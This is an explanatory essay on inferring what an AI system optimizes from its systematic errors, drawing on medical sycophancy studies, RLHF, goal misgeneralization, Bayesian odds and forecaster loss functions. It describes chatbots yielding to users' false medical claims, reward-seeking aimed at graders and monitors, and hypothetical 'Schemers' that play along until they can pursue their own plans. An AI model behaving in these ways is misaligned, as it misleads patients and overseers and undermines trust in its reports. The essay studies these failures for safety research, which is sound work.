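# Inferring what an AI system optimizes from its systematic errors

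## What it means to ask what an AI system optimizes

An AI system that learns from data and feedback does not come with a readable statement of what it optimizes. Developers choose the data and the scoring, and training adjusts the system's numerical parameters until it scores well, but people find those parameters very hard to interpret. One way to infer what the system optimizes is to study its mistakes. Correct answers are weak evidence because many different objectives lead to the same ones. A recurring mistake may fit one objective and conflict with another. This approach draws on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that use an agent's behaviour to estimate the reward it pursues, and on the work of psychologists who infer a person's method from their wrong answers.

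In 2011 the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that pools the results of medical studies, reviewed whether long-term antibiotics prevent urinary tract infections in children. It concluded that only large, well-run trials could settle the question. Its 2019 update concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk of repeat infections, though perhaps only a little, and that doctors must weigh this benefit against antibiotic resistance. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), a study of how medical knowledge goes out of date, includes both conclusions. A doctor who remembers only the 2011 conclusion might tell a chatbot that nobody knows whether the antibiotics work, and ask for confirmation. If the chatbot confirms it, the doctor leaves satisfied with a wrong answer, and an observer who knows the 2019 review may wonder whether the chatbot was aiming to please.

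Language models do make errors of this kind. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models medical exam questions twice, the second time adding a line in which the user recommended a wrong option. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when the user only said they thought the option was correct, and by about 20 when the user also claimed to be a medical expert. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. The term doesn't specify why the model does this. Newer and larger models are more resistant but not immune. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers pressed 20 model configurations with increasingly insistent false claims about patients' records, and even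 GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

### Three candidate objectives

A system's objective is what its choices aim at, and using the word doesn't require assuming that the system has wishes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, treats a motivation as a tendency to favour actions that the system believes will lead to some result. It describes this as only a model of inputs and outputs, useful because it helps people predict the system's decisions.

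An overseer is a person or group that judges a system's behaviour, such as the doctor or the people a developer pays to rate answers during training. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing. It is often automatic. For a coding task, it may run the code against a set of tests.

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human ratings. Finally, they let the language model produce answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

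The human data usually consist of comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question, A and B, and picks one. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model r gives each answer a number, and the predicted chance that the rater picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predicted chances fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is true, so if most raters share the doctor's 2011 view of antibiotics, the outdated answer gets the higher score. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this kind of reason.

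The chatbot might therefore have any of three objectives. With an approval target, its choices aim at being judged favourably. A truth target means that they aim at being correct, and an outcome target that they aim at bringing about good results. In most conversations all three lead to the same reply. The antibiotic question can pull them apart, if the chatbot knows the 2019 review and reads the doctor well:

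| Situation | Approval target | Truth target | Outcome target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor knows the 2019 review | Gives the 2019 conclusion | Gives the 2019 conclusion | Gives the 2019 conclusion |
| Doctor believes the 2011 verdict | Agrees with the doctor | Gives the 2019 conclusion | Gives the 2019 conclusion |
| Doctor knows the 2019 review and prescribes far too many antibiotics | Gives the 2019 conclusion | Gives the 2019 conclusion | May play down the benefit |

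Truth and outcome targets rarely lead a chatbot to give different answers, because correct information usually helps patients. But when a true statement would lead the listener to do harm, a chatbot with an outcome target may distort the facts. So the remark that the evidence is thin could come from an approval target or an outcome target, depending on which doctor the chatbot is talking to.

A claim that a system optimizes for approval must also specify whose approval, because judges disagree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls reward-seeking, in which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring process in a test, or a monitor that watches the system in use. A reward-seeking chatbot that expects its grader to penalise flattery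 would contradict the doctor to win the grader's approval.

### What training rewards and what the system pursues

A system's objective cannot safely be inferred from its training method. RLHF rewards approval, for example, but the resulting chatbot may not aim at approval. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which training selects a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. In its example, an agent navigates mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward, so the reward gives no grounds for preferring either. The two agents would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors.

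The same thing happens in practice. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such cases goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new environment but scores badly on the reward its designers intended, and appears to optimize a different one.

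A system can appear to optimize something without actually optimizing it. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from its behaviour, and they point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An inferred objective is useful only when it predicts what the system will do in situations nobody has yet tried.

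Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain in general terms why training does not guarantee a match. They compare the trained model with the best possible model for the stated objective and split the shortfall into parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Approximation error arises because the network cannot represent the best solution exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are a finite sample of the situations the system will meet, and optimization error because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these terms can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective. Estimation error matters most for the question of aims because a limited sample can fit several aims at once, as in the red doors example, whereas the other two errors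 mainly make a system worse at the task it was already learning.

The stated objective can also differ from what the developers want. In RLHF, they want true and useful answers but reward predicted approval. The two gaps can offset each other, since a model trained for approval may come to aim at truth because raters reward true answers most of the time. *The behavioral selection model* gives reasons for and against expecting training to produce the intended motivation. Where the reward is flawed, a system with the intended motivation gets less reward than one that exploits the flaw, so training pushes against that motivation. But training does not optimize perfectly, and many current models keep habits from pretraining, partly because they never tried the behaviour that would have been rewarded more.

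### Why correct, approved answers leave the question open

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores the conflict between truth and approval through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a component called the reporter answers people's questions about the vault. People train the reporter on cases that they fully understand. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", puts the system's own picture of the vault into human terms. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answer a person would reach from the camera footage. If people judge every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers in training and score equally. Their answers differ when someone tampers with the camera to hide a theft. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better, so training favours it.

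Similarly, a thousand correct answers from the chatbot to well-informed doctors would not help show whether it optimizes for approval, truth or outcomes, because a chatbot optimizing for any of the three would give those answers.

A system's aim becomes harder to infer from its errors as the system becomes more skilled. A weak system that optimizes for approval often misjudges its overseers. It may flatter a rater who wanted candour, or cite a source that the rater distrusts. These errors are evidence about its aim, but they become rarer as the system gets better at predicting its overseers. Højmark and colleagues observe that a reward-seeking model receives high reward when it correctly anticipates its grader, so the training process has no way to penalise the strategy behind its behaviour.

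In a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Cotra compares the overseer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who care about the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child now, and Schemers play along until they have the job and can follow their own plans. (A Schemer's objective lies outside the three targets, since it seeks approval only as a means.) The child can observe only outward behaviour, and capable applicants of every kind can pass any test an eight-year-old could design. Cotra also reports that optimists expect a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them to probably stay honest where people are confused, because plain honesty is the easiest policy for training to find. This is a claim about what training tends to produce, and the checked answers cannot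 confirm it.

The better a system predicts its overseers, the more closely it copies their errors, which makes the pattern of errors easier to detect for anyone who knows the right answer. This helps in the antibiotics case, where we have the 2019 review, but not on questions where nobody knows better than the overseers.

### Aim, belief and ability

Systematic errors recur in the same direction under the same conditions, while random errors have no stable direction across attempts. Christophe and colleagues use a version of this distinction to measure sycophancy. After the user recommends a wrong option, a model may switch to that option or to another wrong one that nobody mentioned. They take the second kind of switch as a sign of general instability and subtract an allowance for it from their sycophancy score.

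A systematic error can fit several objectives. The data identify an objective only if, together with the assumptions, they rule out every other. In the maze example, a single run in a maze with a blue door and a red object would identify the agent's objective if doors and redness were the only candidates and the agent made no mistakes. The run itself cannot establish either assumption. There are proofs that behaviour alone cannot identify an objective without assumptions about mistakes. An error that does not identify the objective can still shift the odds between two candidates, by an amount called the Bayes factor.

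The condition about blunders is harder to meet, because an error can come from a system's aim, a false belief or limited ability.

A systematic error may come from a false belief. Vladika and colleagues asked eight language models, released between 2023 and January 2025, 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. The prompts contained no user opinion for a model to flatter. Between 32% and 41% of the answers matched the superseded verdict. With only three possible verdicts, guessing would give about the same result, so these percentages are weak evidence on their own. The models' explanations are better evidence. When the researchers read them, outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, and in the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, the earliest reviews appeared most often. The imagined chatbot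 may therefore agree with the doctor only because both learned from the same old literature. But models do not always favor older information. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on superseded guidelines was only about a quarter to a half of accuracy on current ones, so whether a false belief explains an error depends on the model and the question.

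Limited ability can produce the same wrong answer even when the right information is in the prompt. For each of 1,709 guideline revisions, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases and fully incorporated it into its advice in 77.9%. Most failures were omissions or misstatements of detail, but some answers kept the old advice. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept it in 5.9% of cases. Telling that model to prioritise the revised evidence lowered this share to 4.3% but barely changed the rate of full incorporation. An instruction can therefore remove some of the old advice, but most of the shortfall seems to come from limited ability.

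We can check the antibiotic chatbot by asking it the same question without the doctor. Christophe and colleagues build this check into their score, which counts only questions that a model answered correctly before the user interfered. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) includes simulated patients who state no belief, as a control, and others who insist they have diseases that do not exist. In one example, Gemma 3 27B began with the correct diagnosis but within one turn replaced it with "Vorliera syndrome", which the model cannot have learned from an old textbook because the researchers had made it up.

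The system's beliefs may still explain some of these errors. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a system that aims at truth but is unsure of its answer might reasonably move towards it. Accuracy falls further when the user claims to be a medical expert, as one would expect both from a system that weighs testimony and from one that seeks approval. But when Christophe and colleagues moved the claim of expertise from the user's message into the standing instructions that precede the conversation, most of the effect vanished, although the model had much the same information about who was asking. This is evidence against the testimony account. They conclude that the models lack a robust system of beliefs. If that is right, some of these errors may not reflect any stable aim.

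Errors of ability should shrink as models improve, while errors of aim may persist or grow, so comparing successive models can help tell them apart. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in new conditions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, and notes that better planning can make the second kind worse because it pursues that goal more effectively. A single error can also involve both aim and ability. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker can be mistaken about what its grader rewards, or about whether a grader is present. For example, a chatbot that optimizes for approval might mistake a well-informed doctor for a believer in the 2011 verdict. It would then repeat the verdict and displease the doctor, and its error would look like ignorance.

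## How an error can favour one objective over another

A single wrong answer rarely settles what a system aims at, but it can make one aim more likely relative to another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds. An observer who thinks a chatbot is four times as likely to have a truth target as an approval target puts the odds of approval to truth at 1 to 4. Once the observer sees the chatbot's answer to some question, the odds become

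P(approval | answer) / P(truth | answer) = [P(approval) / P(truth)] × [P(answer | approval) / P(answer | truth)].

The bar means "given", so P(answer | approval) is the probability that a system with an approval target gives this answer. The left side is the odds after seeing the answer, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the Bayes factor, the number of times more probable the answer is under one hypothesis than under the other. A Bayes factor of 8 turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 2 to 1. A factor below 1 moves the odds towards the truth target, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. When the chatbot gives the 2019 conclusion on antibiotics to a doctor who already knows it, the factor is close to 1, because a system with either target would almost certainly give that answer.

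An error can be informative even if it is rare. If approval-aimed systems make a certain mistake 2% of the time and truth-aimed systems make it 0.1% of the time, seeing it once multiplies the odds of approval over truth by 20. But this factor only compares hypotheses the observer has thought of. If the chatbot has some other objective, such as appearing cooperative until it can follow its own plans, the odds between approval and truth may shift a lot even though both hypotheses are false.

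### What each target predicts

To predict a system's answer from its objective, the observer must also make assumptions about what the system believes, both about the subject of the question and about the overseer. The table gives the expected answer in four situations, assuming that the system is competent and that its beliefs are correct except where noted.

| Situation | Approval target | Truth target | Outcome target |
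|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is wrong and the system knows it | Repeats the overseer's mistake | Gives the correct answer | Gives the correct answer, unless the mistake would lead to a better result |
| The overseer is right, but the system thinks the overseer holds a mistaken view | Gives the mistaken view, which the overseer rejects | Gives the correct answer | Gives the correct answer, perhaps while arguing against a view that the overseer does not hold |
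| The system is wrong about the world and knows that the overseer disagrees | Gives the overseer's answer, which is correct | Gives its own wrong answer | Gives its own wrong answer |
| A false but comforting answer would help the listener | Gives whichever answer the overseer would rate higher | Gives the true answer | Gives the comforting answer |

The case of a mistaken overseer is the easiest to set up, because it requires only a question with a known answer and a person who gets it wrong. It distinguishes optimizing for approval from optimizing for either of the other two targets.

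A system that seeks approval but misjudges what its overseer believes can look merely ignorant. An observer can tell approval-seeking from ignorance only by finding out what the system thought the overseer believed. If the antibiotic chatbot repeated the 2011 verdict only to doctors who mentioned that they had trained decades ago, and gave everyone else the 2019 conclusion, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

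When a system has a false belief, a correct answer can be evidence that it optimizes for approval. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong drug dose when asked anonymously, but the right dose when a pharmacist mentions that dose first. The Bayes factor is closer to 1 than the table suggests, because a system that aims at truth may also defer to an expert.

A comforting falsehood distinguishes the outcome target from the other two only if the overseer would penalize it. Suppose a frightened patient asks whether an operation is dangerous, and would refuse a treatment they need if they heard the true figure. If the patient rates the conversation, a system with an approval target and one with an outcome target may both play down the risk. If a hospital reviewer instead reads the transcript and marks down every false statement, the system with the approval target gives the true figure and the one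 with the outcome target still plays down the risk. An observer therefore needs at least two kinds of question to tell all three targets apart. On some, the overseer should be mistaken, and on others, a falsehood should help but be something the overseer would punish.

### An invented example

The following reviewer, chatbot and percentages are imaginary. A reviewer rates a chatbot's answers to medical questions and sometimes gets the medicine wrong. An observer with a reliable answer key picks out ten questions on which the reviewer holds a wrong view that the chatbot can see. On such questions an approval-aimed system repeats the reviewer's answer 80% of the time, and a truth-aimed system does so 10% of the time, through mistakes of its own. Otherwise the system gives the correct answer. (Real systems also give other wrong answers, which the example leaves out.)

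| What the chatbot does | Probability with an approval target | Probability with a truth target | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the reviewer's wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Gives the correct answer | 0.20 | 0.90 | about 0.22 |

Each match with the reviewer multiplies the odds of approval by 8, and each correct answer multiplies them by about 0.22, which means dividing by 4.5. Suppose that the chatbot matches the reviewer five times and answers correctly five times. The combined Bayes factor is

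8⁵ × 0.222⁵ = 32,768 × 0.00054 ≈ 18.

An observer who started with even odds now has odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of approval, a probability of roughly 95%. One who started at 1 to 4 ends at about 4.4 to 1, or 82%. The same ten answers do not help distinguish a truth target from an outcome target, since a system with an outcome target would also give the correct answer on most of these questions.

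The figure of 18 is sensitive to single answers. If one of the five matches had been a correct answer instead, the combined factor would have been about 0.5, which is 36 times smaller, and the odds would have moved 2 to 1 towards truth. An observer can make the result steadier by adding questions that the reviewer gets wrong, but these become rarer as reviewers improve.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that, once the objective is fixed, each answer is independent of the others. If all five matches come from one misunderstanding about antibiotics that the observer has asked about in five ways, they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and their combined factor would be nearer 8 than 32,768.

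The result also suggests that something is wrong with the assumptions, because it is unlikely under either hypothesis. An approval-aimed system that matches the reviewer 80% of the time would produce exactly five matches in ten only about 2.6% of the time, and a truth-aimed system that matches 10% of the time would do so about 0.15% of the time. The result favours the approval hypothesis by about 18 to 1, even though neither hypothesis fits it well.

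### When the system shares the reviewer's misconception

The most important assumption is the 10% rate, which depends on the reviewer's mistakes not being shared by the chatbot. But both may have learned from the same outdated sources. Suppose a truth-aimed system shares the reviewer's misconception on 60% of these questions and gives the wrong answer because it believes it.

| What the chatbot does | Probability with an approval target | Probability with a truth target | Bayes factor |
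|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the reviewer's wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | about 1.33 |
| Gives the correct answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

Five matches and five correct answers now give 1.33⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.13, or about 7.6 to 1 in favour of truth. The chatbot's answers are the same, but changing one assumption about what a truth-aimed system would believe has reversed which objective the evidence favours. The new assumption also fits the record much better, because a system with a 60% rate produces exactly five matches in ten about 20% of the time.

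An observer will often be unsure which assumption is right. The probability of the answers given a truth target is then an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. With the numbers above, a one-in-eight chance that the chatbot learned the misconception is enough to lower the combined Bayes factor from 18 to about 1. The matches are therefore useful evidence for an approval target only if the observer is quite confident that the system knew the misconception was false.

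The simplest remedy is the check that Christophe and colleagues use: first asking each question without the user's opinion. Another is to choose unusual mistakes over common ones. If a reviewer misreads a figure on one patient's chart, a truth-aimed system with access to the chart is unlikely to make the same misreading. If it would do so only 1% of the time, and an approval-aimed system would do so 80% of the time, a single match multiplies the odds that the system is approval-aimed rather than truth-aimed by 80. A popular myth gives a much smaller factor, because a truth-aimed system can also learn it from ordinary text.

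### What the direction of an error implies about costs

If a system's numerical answers are consistently too high or too low, the direction of the error is evidence about its objective. Economists have studied such errors in human forecasters for decades. They describe a forecaster's objective with a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to every possible error, and assume that the forecaster picks the number with the lowest expected penalty.

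Consider an invented hospital planner who forecasts how many beds the hospital will need tomorrow. Each bed that stands empty wastes £100, and each patient left without a bed costs £300. If the planner raises the forecast by one bed, the extra bed wastes £100 on days when the forecast already covered everyone, and saves £300 on the other days. Write q for the probability that the forecast already covers everyone. Raising the forecast pays as long as

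300 × (1 − q) > 100 × q,

which holds until q reaches 0.75. The planner should therefore choose the number that covers demand on 75% of days. Statisticians call this number the 75% quantile, the value that the outcome has a 75% chance of not exceeding.

In general, suppose the penalty per unit of error is α for a forecast that is too low and 1 − α for one that is too high, where α is between 0 and 1. The best forecast is then the α quantile, and α/(1 − α) is the penalty for undershooting relative to overshooting. An observer can work backwards from the errors to the penalties. If a planner's forecasts are too high 75% of the time, α is 0.75, and the planner's penalty for undershooting is three times its penalty for overshooting. If the penalties are equal, α is 0.5 and the best forecast is the median, which is too high about as often as it is too low.

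A short record gives only a rough estimate. If 15 of 20 forecasts are too high, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of overshoots is about 53% to 89%. The implied ratio of the undershoot penalty to the overshoot penalty is then between about 1.1 and 8.

The ratio also depends on how costs grow with the size of a miss. If costs grow with the square of the miss, and demand follows a bell curve, a planner who overshoots 75% of the time must regard undershooting as about 5.5 times as costly. *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences* (Lieli and Stinchcombe, 2012) shows that a forecaster who measures misses in ordinary units and one who measures them on a stretched scale, such as a logarithmic one, will issue the same forecasts in every situation if they share the same α. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) concludes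 more generally that forecasts and outcomes alone can't reveal the loss function. They can reveal which summary of the forecaster's beliefs the forecast represents, such as a particular quantile or the average, but only if those beliefs vary enough. The average and the median are equal when a distribution is symmetric, so a record of only symmetric cases can't show which of the two a forecaster reports.

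Yes-or-no predictions show more plainly why an observer needs varied cases. Suppose that a symptom checker tells users whether to see a doctor, and that a missed illness is three times as bad as a needless visit. The checker should recommend a visit whenever the probability of illness is at least 25%. If the two errors were equally bad, the cutoff would be 50%. Lieli and Stinchcombe point out that in problems of this kind an observer can recover only the cutoff, and that two cutoffs produce different behaviour only when some case falls between them. Patients with a 5% or 90% chance of illness, however many there were, would not help the observer decide between 25% and 50%, but a single patient at 40% would, if the observer knew that the checker had assigned that probability.

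A lean in numerical answers is mainly evidence against truth as the target. A system that aims only to be as close as possible to the correct answer has no obvious reason to prefer errors on one side. A lean does much less to separate approval from outcomes. The planner may overshoot because patients without beds suffer, or because a manager complains three times as loudly about shortages as about waste. Both motives lead to the 75% quantile. To separate them, the observer would need a case where the harm and the complaints differ, such as a ward whose shortages the manager never hears about.

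### Estimates from real forecasters

*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005) turned this reasoning into a statistical method. Earlier tests usually assumed that forecasters minimize squared error, which penalizes overshoots and undershoots equally, and then checked whether the forecasts were rational. This method estimates which loss function would make the observed forecasts rational, and it doesn't require access to the forecasters' models. The loss is α|e|ᵖ when the outcome exceeds the forecast and (1 − α)|e|ᵖ when it falls short, where e is the outcome minus the forecast and p is 1 or 2. When p = 2, the simplest estimate of α is the total size of the overshoots divided by the total size of all the misses. If forecasts were too high by 40 points in total and too low by 60, the estimate would be 0.4.

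A single estimate of α can explain any average bias, so the method needs a further check. The observer re-estimates α using facts the forecaster knew at the time, such as the size of the previous error. If the bias arises because the forecaster treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, one value of α should fit throughout. If the forecaster neglected useful information, the estimates will differ depending on which facts are used, and a test statistic will be large.

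The economists applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries, made by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Once they allowed overshooting and undershooting to carry different penalties, they rarely rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational. A later study of 15 European governments, *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss*, found that the implied penalties became more unequal ahead of parliamentary elections and at longer forecast horizons. Governments under a fiscal rule behaved as if the penalty for predicting too healthy a budget was larger than the penalty for an equally large miss in the other direction. The link with elections supports the explanation that the penalties are unequal, since an election gives officials a reason to prefer certain errors, but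 it is not decisive because officials may also become sincerely more hopeful before a vote.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann next studied forecasts of American economic growth in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005, published in a journal in 2008). They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that collects predictions without specifying what forecasters should minimize. Most participants had answered only a few times, so they kept the 108 of 512 who had made at least 20 forecasts of nominal output between 1968 and 2004. Of these, 90 had predicted too little growth on average. The mean shortfall across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points a year.

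The economists then ran the test with seven sets of facts that the forecasters could have used. When they assumed that predicting too much growth was as bad as predicting too little, between 19 and 56 of the 108 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. When they let α vary, between 3 and 14 failed. About five would fail by chance alone. Most of the estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, predicting too much growth is one and a half times as bad as predicting too little. Elliott and colleagues consider this difference modest and count that in favour of their explanation. The explanation would have been hard to believe if the forecasts had been rational only for someone who considered overprediction a hundred times worse than underprediction.

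They also checked whether the costs of errors varied with forecasters' jobs, using another survey that records where each participant works. Academics, who seem to have the least reason to prefer one kind of error, had values of α closer to one half than forecasters in industry and banking. The test rejected the joint hypothesis of equal costs and rationality for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six of the 15 in banking. The groups are very small, but the comparison adds outside knowledge about who would suffer from which mistake, which forecast errors alone cannot provide.

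Human forecasters also have approval and outcome targets. Elliott and colleagues describe economic models in which analysts mainly want clients to think they are skilled, so they issue forecasts that depart from their private information. They also cite a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner of commercial interest rate forecasts. The forecasts had very large squared errors but were very good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall, which was closer to what made money for traders. An observer who assumed the forecasters were aiming for truth and measured squared error would have concluded that they were incompetent.

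### Plain misjudgment produces the same bias

Forecasts that lean in one direction may reflect a false belief, even when they seem to show that the forecaster considers one kind of error worse. If the hospital's demand follows a bell curve centred on 100 beds with a standard deviation of 10, a planner who knows this and considers shortages three times as bad as waste forecasts about 107 beds. A second planner, who considers them equally bad but wrongly believes that demand centres on 107, also forecasts 107. Their records are identical, and both overshoot 75% of the time. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the general point that, when inferring preferences, it is hard to tell poor decisions under one set of preferences from good decisions under another.

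In the growth forecasts, Elliott and colleagues also show that misusing information can offset the effect of treating one kind of error as worse than the other, so that a standard test detects no problem. A forecaster who shades predictions down to avoid overpredicting, but is also too optimistic about the economy, may be right on average. When one kind of error is treated as sufficiently worse than the other, a bias of 3.5 standard errors can be virtually undetectable. They add that their own test has little power on records as short as 20 quarters, so forecasters who pass it are not necessarily rational.

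Changing the amount of uncertainty can help separate the two planners. On days when the standard deviation of demand is only 2 beds, the planner who fears shortages needs only a small margin and forecasts about 101. On days when it is 20, the same planner forecasts about 113. The planner with the fixed false belief forecasts 107 on both. But the comparison would fail for a planner who becomes more pessimistic as demand becomes less predictable, because those forecasts could exactly match those of the planner who fears shortages.

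Real forecasts often show patterns that a constant penalty for error does not explain. Schmidt and colleagues examined the US Federal Reserve's growth forecasts and a European weather centre's rainfall forecasts for London. Both tended to exaggerate when an extreme event was expected, so the quantile they corresponded to changed with the situation. The rainfall forecasts came from a computer model that many people had tuned over time towards results they thought good, possibly without ever writing down what they wanted.

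One response to such patterns is to let the loss from an error vary as well. Other economists have done this for the Federal Reserve's forecasts, using a loss function that depends on the level of growth as well as on the error, and found that the forecasts then looked rational. But the more freely the loss can vary, the more records of errors it can fit, and a hypothesis that could fit any record gains little support from fitting this one.

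Researchers have also found specific signs of misjudgment. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that IMF forecasts of more than ten economic quantities in over 150 countries overreact to news. A forecaster who treats errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other, always to the same degree, has no obvious reason to overreact. Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski-Ribeiro (2025), in *Fiscal Forecasting Rationality Among Expert Forecasters*, found that private experts' budget forecasts for four large economies from 1993 to 2023 were consistent with noisy information, in which forecasters see the economy only through imperfect signals.

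The most direct way to separate a forecaster's beliefs from their objective is to collect the beliefs as well as the forecast. The Survey of Professional Forecasters does this by also asking participants how probable they think various ranges of growth and inflation are. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* found that the single-number forecasts tended to be more optimistic than the centre of the same person's probabilities, and that people who gave optimistic numbers in one survey tended to do so again in the next. A false belief about the economy cannot explain this gap, because each forecast is compared with the forecaster's own beliefs.

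This finding is hard to reconcile with the explanation that forecasters were more averse to overpredicting growth than to underpredicting it. Forecasters with that aversion should have reported numbers below the centre of their beliefs, whereas a rosy growth forecast is above it. If the 108 forecasters also reported numbers above the centre of their beliefs, and their forecasts were still too low, then their beliefs were even lower. Misjudgment would then explain the shortfall, and the estimated α of about 0.4 would describe an aversion they did not have. The two papers may cover different years and measures of growth, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it shows how an observer who cannot see the forecasters' beliefs could infer a precise and plausible aversion from what was really a mistake about the economy.

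## Telling systematic errors from random ones

An observer can ask a language model the same question many times and see which errors recur in the same direction and which vary. The model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and it writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text at random from weighted possibilities, so its answers may differ. An economist cannot do this with a human forecaster, who would remember the first prediction.

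Suppose a chatbot sometimes makes a calculation error and recommends a wrong drug dose, and the dose varies between attempts. Such errors are about as likely if the chatbot optimizes for approval as if it optimizes for truth, so their Bayes factor is close to 1. If the chatbot instead recommends the doctor's own wrong dose in most attempts, an objective might explain the pattern.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

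Statisticians separate the recurring part of an error from the varying part. In an invented example, two chatbots each answer the same medical question 20 times. The question has four options, and A is correct. Both choose A five times. The first chooses B the other 15 times, while the second spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D.

To compare them, the observer writes each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest. The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the average of the first chatbot's answers is (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0). The squared distance between two lists is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Then

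error = bias² + variance,

where the error is the average squared distance from the chatbot's answers to the correct one, bias² is the squared distance from its average answer to the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance from its answers to its own average. For the first chatbot, a wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from A, and 75% of its answers are wrong, so the error is 1.5. Its bias² is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, which leaves a variance of 0.375.

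| Chatbot | Answers (A, B, C, D) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly chooses B | 5, 15, 0, 0 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Spreads its answers evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |

The chatbots are equally accurate, but the first one's errors are more systematic. The second chatbot is only guessing, but half of its error still counts as bias because the average of its guesses is far from A. Bias in this sense therefore includes ignorance. Measuring it also requires an answer key, which measuring variance does not.

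### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. They link bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance to behaviour that serves no goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of the variances over all questions) / (sum of the errors over all questions).

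A model with an error-incoherence of 0 makes the same mistakes every time, while at 1 its mistakes have no consistent part. A model can therefore make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. The main version of the measure replaces squared distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way to compare probability distributions, but the reported patterns are similar with both.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025 and well behind the best current models. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they collected 30 answers, three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. On SWE-bench, which tests fixing real software problems, they ran each model 30 times per task and recorded which automated tests its code passed. They also asked safety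 questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective, and counted the safe answer as correct.

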